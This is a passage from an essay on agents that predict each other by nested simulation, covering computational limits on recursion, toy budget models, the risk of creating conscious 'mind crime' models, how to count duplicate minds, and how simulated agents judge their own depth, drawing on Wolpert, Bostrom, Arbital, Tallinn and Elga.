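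This rules out the most literal form of mutual simulation. Suppose that A and B have equal machines, that each decides only after running the other in full, and that reproducing one step of a program takes at least one step. Let x be the number of steps A takes to decide and y the number B takes. A has to reproduce all of B's steps and then take at least one more to act on the result, and B has to do the same with A's:

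x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x + 1

Together these conditions give x ≥ x + 2, which no finite number satisfies. Faster processors don't help, because x and y are numbers of steps, not seconds. The conditions still conflict if one step of A's machine does as much as ten of B's. In that case x only has to be at least y/10 + 1, but B needs ten steps to reproduce each of A's, so y has to be at least 10x + 1. The same argument applies to memory, because each agent's memory has to hold a complete copy of the other's with some room left over.

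GroundedFairBots avoid an infinite regress because each run only has to contain runs shorter than itself. A real program with nine simulations below it runs a program with eight below it, which runs one with seven, and so on. Agents that use proofs or caching avoid the regress by skipping steps.

A computer can even simulate itself in full, if the result is allowed to arrive late. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) considers a computer that simulates the whole universe containing it. This seems impossible because the computer would need more power than it has, and because its simulation would contain a computer running a simulation, and so on forever. Wolpert compares the first objection to an old argument that no machine could build a copy of itself without destroying itself, which John von Neumann refuted by designing one that could.

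Wolpert proves that, for any length of time, some program eventually halts and outputs the state of the whole universe, including the computer, at the end of that time. The proof uses Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can work with its own complete description, much as quining does. It assumes that a program could compute how the universe changes, and that the universe can hold a general-purpose computer whose memory can keep growing. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

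The regress ends because the simulation finishes later than the moment it describes. Suppose the computer takes ten minutes to simulate one minute. In the first minute, it simulates only six seconds. In those six seconds, the simulated computer simulates 0.6 seconds, and the next one down simulates 0.06. Soon the simulated time is too short for even one step of computation. After ten minutes, the real computer has a complete picture of the universe at minute one, including itself with its simulation a tenth finished.

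The delay that makes self-simulation possible also makes it useless for A and B's bargain. A needs to know B's decision, which B makes only after its simulation of A has finished. If each result arrives after the moment it describes, each agent would have to decide after the other, which is impossible.

### A toy model

Agents with limited computation can still nest models if each model uses much less computation than the agent running it. In a toy example with invented numbers, each agent models b = 100 partners and spends a share r = 1/1,000 of its computation on each. The agents inside the models divide their computation in the same way. Agent A has 10¹⁵ times the computation needed to run the smallest useful model, meaning one that gives its owner any information about a partner.

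| Depth | Number of models | Budget of each (cheapest useful model = 1) | Part of A's budget at this depth and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10¹² | 10% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10⁹ | 1% |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 4 | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 1 | 0.001% |

A model at depth 6 would have only a thousandth of the computation it needs, so the nesting stops at depth 5. The 10 billion models at depth 5 together use one part in 100,000 of A's computation. The percentages in the table can't be added to get a larger total, because the 1% at depth 2 is part of the 10% at depth 1.

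At depth d there are bᵈ models, each with a fraction rᵈ of the budget, so together they use (br)ᵈ. The product br is the fraction of its computation that each agent spends on modeling others. Changing b and r gives quite different results:

| Partners b | Share r for each | Spent on modeling (br) | Deepest level | Models there | Part of A's budget they use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 10% | 5 | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
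| 10 | 1/1,000 | 1% | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 900 | 1/1,000 | 90% | 5 | 590 trillion | 59% |
| 100 | 1/200 | 50% | 6 | 1 trillion | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 49 | 1 | 1 in 560 trillion |

For a given budget, the number of levels depends only on r. With r at 1/1,000, A would need a budget a thousand times larger to add one more level. The share of computation that the deep levels use depends on br. It is negligible unless agents spend most of their computation on modeling others, as in the row with 900 partners, where only a tenth is left for everything else. If each agent has more than one partner, the deepest level contains the most models, even when it uses a tiny share of the budget.

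Caching, or reusing a model instead of running an identical one again, can greatly reduce the number of models but saves little computation. Suppose that A and its 100 partners form a closed group in which everyone models everyone else, and that any two models of the same civilization at the same depth are identical. Then A needs at most 101 distinct models at each depth, or about 500 in all, instead of roughly 10 billion. This saves A only about 1% of its budget, because everything from depth 2 down used no more than that without caching. The assumption that the models are identical is strong, since B and a third civilization, C, might have quite different information about a fourth.

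### Overhead

The toy model assumes that simulating an operation takes no more computation than performing it. Writers on nested simulation have mostly considered this overhead while asking whether our own world might be a simulation. Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* estimates that most of the computation needed to simulate people would go to their brains, but adds that simulating their computers might come to take the most as they built more and faster ones. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites Bostrom on how quickly nesting increases the computation required, and infers that glitches from a shortage of computing power are more likely at deeper levels.

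A simulated computer adds to the host's work when the host saves computation by leaving out detail that nobody is looking at, because the host can't leave out the workings of a running computer. A host that already simulated every atom would do the same amount of work whatever the atoms in a computer were doing. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, think most simulations would leave out detail, because simulating a whole world down to its smallest parts would take vastly more computation than simulating the brains in it.

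Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also allow for inefficiency by counting how many real operations the host needs for each simulated one. This factor compounds with depth. If it is 10 in the toy model, a model at depth 1 gets 10¹² units of A's computation but performs only 10¹¹ units of useful work. Useful work per model falls to 10⁷ units at depth 2, 1,000 at depth 3, and a tenth of a unit at depth 4. That last amount is too little, so the nesting stops at depth 3, with a million models there. They point out that a host could recover some of the loss by intercepting the inner computations and running them directly. If A could do this so well that the factor of 10 applied only once, the nesting would reach depth 4.

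For whole civilizations, they derive a limit on how many people each level can support. Let G be the amount of computation that an average person devotes to simulating others, measured in the cost of one simulated brain, and let f be the efficiency, so that f is 1/2 if each simulated operation takes two real ones. Simulating one person costs 1 for the brain and at least G more for the simulations that this person runs in turn. Each person at one level can therefore pay for at most

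fG / (1 + G)

people at the next, which is less than f however large G is. G could be enormous. By their estimate, a computer with the mass of a human brain, using a billionth of the computing power that physics allows, could run about 10²⁵ brains. But if f is 1/2, each level still has less than half the population of the one above it.

In the toy model, by contrast, each level has a hundred times as many models as the one above. The two results differ because each model in the toy model uses a thousandth as much computation as one a level above, whereas Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard assume that the people and their worlds are about equally complex at every level. Their limit also depends on the simulated people running simulations of their own. If they never did, the host could simulate far more people.

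A host could also run detailed models slowly. The people inside would not notice, because everything they could use as a clock would slow down too. But the delays multiply with depth, so if each level ran at a thousandth of the speed of the one above, simulating one second at depth 5 would take A about 32 million years. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect most civilizations to prefer simulating fewer people at a higher speed.

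One argument that the number of nested simulations must be finite is that each level has less computing power than the one above, so eventually too little remains to support a civilization. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by dividing a civilization's computing power equally among its simulations. Part of each share goes to generating the simulated civilization's surroundings, and only the rest is available for simulations of its own. The last generation can never build a computer able to simulate conscious beings.

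The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, an article about Wolpert's work, disputes this. In Wolpert's mathematics, deeper simulations don't have to be weaker, and an infinite chain of simulated universes is consistent. But the mathematics concerns what a computer can work out with as much time and memory as it needs. Under those conditions, a simulated general-purpose computer can do everything its host can, though it takes longer. A has a finite computer and a deadline for allocating its star, so for A each level of nesting leaves less computation for the next.

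## Whether nesting adds to the number of minds

If A simulates B in enough detail, the simulated inhabitants of B might be conscious. Some of them might suffer, and A would probably delete them all once it had its answer. If the simulated B also ran detailed models, those could contain conscious beings too, and so on at each deeper level. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" for such wrongs in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They happen entirely inside a computation, so an agent could commit them without an outsider noticing.

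*Mindcrime*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, explains how predicting people could create new minds. It draws a comparison with modeling an airplane. A rough model needs only the airplane's shape, mass and engine power, while a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. Similarly, the more accurately a model predicts a person, the more its workings may resemble that person's thinking. The model could then be a person, even if it isn't the same person as the original. A careful predictor would also try many hypotheses about each individual, so predicting seven billion people could involve far more than seven billion models.

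Arbital gives three reasons why a powerful AI might model whole civilizations this closely. It might suspect that aliens live nearby. It might wonder whether it is in a simulation itself, and who would be running it. Or it might care about the effects its decisions have through copies of it that other civilizations simulate. This last reason is close to A's reason for modeling B.

Some philosophers deny that a simulation could be conscious. John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, since someone who knew no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following written rules. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* questions whether any system with the right organization would be conscious, even one made of beer cans and string. If these doubts are correct, A's models contain no minds at any depth.

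Suppose a detailed enough simulation is conscious. Nesting it inside another simulation would not in itself change that. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a software agent perceives its surroundings as a stream of bits and works the same way whether the bits come from the world or from a simulation. The number of minds that nesting adds would depend on how many models it adds and how detailed they are.

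### Searching for partners

The number of simulated minds could be enormous even without much nesting. In *Why Now?*, Jaan Tallinn (2012) imagines superintelligences that want to communicate but are too far apart for signals to pass between them, so each one runs interactive simulations of the others. Since a superintelligence doesn't know which others exist, it has to search through the possible ones by simulating the histories that could produce them.

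Many of these histories begin in the same way, so the superintelligence avoids computing a shared past more than once. It runs one history to the end, backs up a step, tries a different continuation, then backs up two steps, and so on. Suppose that history splits in two every ten years. After ten splits there is one version of the first decade and 1,024 versions of the last. The search simulates 2,047 decades in total, instead of the 11,264 needed to run every history separately. About half of those 2,047 are versions of the final decade before a superintelligence appears.

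Tallinn hypothesizes that this explains why we seem to live just before such an event, even though few of the universe's years are like that. One objection is that we aren't close enough to it. If history split every second instead of every ten years, half of all simulated seconds would be the last one, and we should expect to be a moment away from superintelligence instead of years or decades. Superintelligences would also presumably be more interested in one another than in their primitive ancestors, and might devote few resources to simulating them. A possible reply is that studying origins is a good way to work out what other superintelligences are like.

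Treating our position as evidence is also a problem. Suppose two searches each contain 1,024 versions of our decade, but superintelligence arrives at the end of the decade in one, while history continues and splits again in the other. One common rule favors a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers it places in exactly our situation. Both searches place the same number there, so our experience doesn't favor either, and anyone who thinks we are near the end needs some other reason.

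These objections weaken Tallinn's explanation of our own century, but a superintelligence might run such a search anyway. The huge number of minds would come mostly from the breadth of the search. All the simulated histories are at depth 1, and nesting begins only if the superintelligence runs a simulated rival long enough for it to start its own search.

### Fewer minds than models

If A can predict B without simulating it, A may not need to create another mind. Two FairBots, for example, cooperate because of a short proof, without running each other, and Critch expects distant civilizations to rely mostly on reasoning about shared norms. Both examples count against Tallinn's suggestion that even a superintelligence may have to run simulations to predict and plan.

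It is less clear whether fixed points add minds. Once A has a consistent set of predictions, it can read off B's choice without running B. But A has to find the predictions first, and the search that Leike and colleagues describe does this partly by running the programs being predicted. If those programs are detailed descriptions of conscious beings, the search might run parts of their lives many times.

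When agents do use nested simulations, the deeper models may be too crude to be minds. In the toy model above, where each agent spends a thousandth of its computation on each of 100 partners, the number of minds depends on how much computation a mind requires:

| Computation a mind requires (cheapest useful model = 1) | Deepest level with minds | Minds in all of A's models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | About 10 billion |
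| 1,000 | 4 | About 101 million |
| 1 million | 3 | About 1 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 10,100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 100 |
| More than 1 trillion | None | 0 |

Each time the requirement rises by a factor of 1,000, the number of minds falls by a factor of about 100. If A's whole budget is M times what a mind requires, the number of minds is roughly M to the power 2/3. With b partners, each given a share r of the budget, the power is log b / log(1/r). If a mind requires a trillion units, nesting adds no minds, because A's 100 direct models are minds but none of the models inside them are.

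In the top row, almost all the minds are at depth 5, although that level uses only one part in 100,000 of A's computation. Depth 5 matters most morally if every mind counts equally, but if a mind's importance is proportional to the computation behind it, the 10 billion minds there have only about a ten-thousandth of the total importance.

Nesting is still an inefficient way to produce minds. A spends a tenth of its computation on models, which would be enough to run 100 trillion of the smallest minds directly. No arrangement of its models lets A run more minds than its computation can support. The worry is that A might create billions of minds as an unintended by-product of prediction.

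The top row also assumes that the simplest useful model is a mind, which is hard to believe. A one-line rule or a table of past behavior like the one Vidal and Durfee gave their predators can help A predict a partner, but neither seems able to suffer. The true requirement is probably much higher than 1, but nobody knows how much higher.

Arbital argues against requiring too much detail before counting a model as conscious. A model almost certainly doesn't have to include individual neurons, and it may be able to treat some parts of a mind abstractly while computing the rest in enough detail. An efficient model might also represent a range of possible people at once instead of one particular person. This could make it less like a person, but it might still contain enough of the relevant computation to be conscious.

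The requirement also depends on what A needs to know. A might be able to predict B's decision about its star from general facts about B's economy and institutions. But if the decision depends on a close debate among a few leaders, A may have to model how those leaders think, and a good model of a person's reasoning is the kind of model most likely to be a mind.

### Testing for persons

A could avoid the problem if it could reliably recognize models that are not minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test for this in *Nonperson Predicates*. The test must never clear a program that is a person, but it can return "don't know" for programs that are harmless. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this condition but would be useless, so the test must also clear some models that are good enough for A's purposes.

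It is difficult to design a test for whether a model contains a person, even apart from the disagreement about what consciousness is. The test can't approve all simulations of gravity, for instance, because a big enough system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that is running a person. An agent that searches for the most accurate model that passes the test is also likely to find the test's loopholes. If the test rules out the obvious ways of modeling a person, the best remaining model may be an odd-looking program that still contains one.

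One commenter on the Arbital article thought this was too pessimistic, because an AI with only a rough understanding of people's views could tell that they would object to the worst cases, and could ask about the doubtful ones. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might have to simulate a great many people to learn enough about what they would object to.

*The Interests of Digital Minds* warns against treating uncertainty as permission to go ahead. In its example, two exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. The other says they should proceed, since they can't be sure anyone is inside.

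Nesting makes it harder for A to avoid running conscious models, because the simulated B chooses which models to run. If the real B would run a conscious model of A, a perfectly faithful simulation of B has to run one too. A could prevent this by interrupting the simulated B and giving it a stored answer. How many minds this would avoid creating depends on whether identical minds count separately.

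### Identical runs and stored results

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He calls the alternative view, that they share one experience, Unification.

One ethical argument against Unification is that, if it were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing we did would then add any pain to the world.

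Another argument for counting identical experiences separately concerns evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees by mistake. We can trust our own measurement because readings of 2.7 are far more common if 2.7 is the true temperature. But if identical experiences count only once, however often they occur, readings of 3.1 would be just as common, and our measurement would give us no evidence about the true temperature.

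Bostrom could find only one published defense of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of a table. A surgeon swaps one small piece at a time until the brains have changed places. If you are one of these brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter.

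Tallinn's view is somewhere in between. In *Why Now?*, a character, Fred, unknowingly spends a day as two copies in identical rooms. Tallinn says it would be absurd for Fred to ask which room is his, because he is in both. But Tallinn also says we should expect to have the kinds of experience that occur most often, so the number of copies still matters.

For a model detailed enough to be a mind, the two views imply different totals:

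| What A does | Minds under Duplication | Minds under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same model 100 times | 100 | 1 |
| Runs it once and reads the stored result 100 times | 1 | 1 |
| Runs 100 models that differ slightly | 100 | 100 |

If Duplication is true, caching reduces the number of minds, because reading a stored answer doesn't repeat the thinking that produced it. Caching saved A very little computation in the toy model, so A's main reason to use it might be moral. If Unification is true instead, the repeated runs wouldn't have added any minds.

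The difference is greatest for the original regress, where every modeled A would go through exactly the same states as the real A. Under Unification, the regress would contain no experiences beyond those of the real A and B, however deep it went. But no finite computer can run it, and the nested models that A can run will differ from one another in detail and in the information they contain, so Unification would make much less difference to the total.

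### What counts as a separate run

Even under Duplication, it isn't obvious what counts as running a model twice. A commenter on *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* asks how one simulation that double-checks every step differs from two simulations, and whether a simulation on wide circuits is equivalent to two on circuits half as wide.

Bostrom's paper suggests answers to both questions. It describes a computer that runs a conscious program on copper wires and is split lengthwise in stages. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire doesn't create a second mind. Moving the two halves apart doesn't either, if they are already insulated from each other. So the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would flow through the lower half, but afterwards each half would respond to changes on its own.

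By this test, a wide circuit runs one mind and two separate narrow circuits run two. If a computer double-checks its work, the number of minds depends on how it does so. If it performs each tiny step twice and combines the results before going on, neither set of steps can continue independently, so there is one mind. If it runs the whole simulation twice and compares the results at the end, there are two. But Bostrom designed the test for identical circuits side by side, so it doesn't settle whether a model that a simulated mind runs is a separate mind or part of the larger one's thinking.

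Bostrom also argues that there can be a fraction of a mind. Suppose each part of a computer can give the wrong output, but by luck a whole run goes right. If the parts are almost perfectly reliable, the run produces a mind. If their output is completely random, the run only looks like the right computation and produces no mind. Bostrom finds it implausible that a sharp cutoff lies between these extremes, so some runs might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same as a whole mind's, but there would be less of it.

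Crudeness doesn't make A's models fractions of minds. A crude model leaves out detail, which changes what the experience is like, or whether there is one, whereas unreliable parts change how much of an experience there is.

Bostrom's emphasis on how a system would respond if things were different also helps in judging whether checking a proof could create a mind. FairBot reads through an enormous number of possible proofs instead of running its opponent. One of them might record every step of the opponent's reasoning, because a complete record of a program's run proves what the program does. Even if the opponent is a mind, checking that record probably doesn't recreate it on this view. A mind that saw something different would go on to think something different, whereas if a line of the record were different, FairBot would reject the text as an invalid proof. A limit on proof length also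 excludes long records, and the short proof that two FairBots rely on doesn't include a record of anyone's thoughts.

More intelligent forms of reasoning might create additional minds, because A might have to imagine B's deliberations in some detail as a step in working out what B will decide. Butnaru raised the same problem about tests for persons in a comment on the Arbital article. A test that runs a program and asks it whether it is conscious could create a mind before the program answers, and a complicated analysis might create one without running the program.

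### Judging one's own depth

The possibility of nested simulations also raises a question for the agents inside them, which is how deep they should expect to be. Kovarik and colleagues answer this for recursive joint simulation. If the device runs each further simulation with probability s, an agent's probability of being n levels deep is

sⁿ(1 − s)

If the device skips a simulation 1% of the time, s is 0.99, and the agent has a 1% chance of being real and a 37% chance of being at least 100 levels deep.

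The number of simulations the agent has watched does not affect the probability that it is n levels deep. Suppose it has watched five. That happens only if the device ran at least five, which has probability s⁵. The agent is n levels deep if the device ran exactly n + 5, which has probability sⁿ⁺⁵(1 − s). Dividing the second probability by the first gives sⁿ(1 − s) again.

Philosophers disagree about beliefs of this kind in other cases. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who is woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the other waking. Each time she wakes, she is asked how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" say she should answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads, while "halfers" say 1/2, because she has learned nothing about the coin. The dispute arises because Beauty can be in the same position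 twice in a single run of the experiment.

In a joint simulation, this can't happen when an agent chooses its move. However many levels there are, only one copy of the agent has watched exactly five simulations. Thirders and most halfers then agree, because ordinary probability is enough. The exception is a view called single halfing, which first divides the probability of each possible run equally among all the agent's positions in it, and only then takes account of what the agent has seen. With a 1% refusal rate, the rules give these chances of being real:

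| Rule | Before looking at the screen | After seeing that no simulation ran | After watching five simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Double halfing | 4.7% | 1% | 1% |
| Single halfing | 4.7% | 21.5% | 6.6% |

Kovarik and colleagues regard single halfing as unnatural because it gives strange answers even in games without copies or memory loss. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, a player in the first round who follows this rule assigns a probability of only 1/3 to there being a second round.

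An agent doesn't need to be conscious to hold any of these beliefs. A simple program could calculate its chance of being real, so the formula doesn't show how many levels contain minds. Consciousness would matter if an agent knew that it was conscious and that simulations never are, because it would then know that it was real. Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a software agent could be in this position, since the same program runs whether the agent is real or simulated.

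### Dr. Evil and the number of copies

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga considers an agent who has no such device to supply the probabilities. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

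Elga's argument for equal odds uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it and, whatever the result, copy a sleeping man called Al. When Al wakes, he should give heads a 10% chance, and learning that he is the original shouldn't change this. Elga says heads should also have a 10% chance if Al instead learns that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the copy. Both judgments can be right only if, after tails, Al is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and the same then follows for heads.

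To support the disputed step, Elga imagines that the researchers toss a coin and keep the copy in a coma if it lands heads, or the original if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what Al learned, but seems to have no new evidence about the coin. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that anyone who reasons this way makes the same kind of mistake as contestants who stick with their first door in the Monty Hall puzzle, when switching would double their chance of winning. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that Elga's derivation is circular. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles like Elga's confuse not knowing the odds with knowing that they are equal.

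Agents in a joint simulation don't need Elga's principle, because the refusal rate already gives them the odds. Threatening to torture their simulated copies would also have no effect, because these agents care only about what happens in the real world.

Elga is uneasy about one consequence of the principle. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling the base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own that would be tortured if they surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of them. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could have created millions of brains himself. If A and B cared what happened to their simulated copies, they could get into a similar race, and each would have a reason to create more minds than it needed to predict the other.
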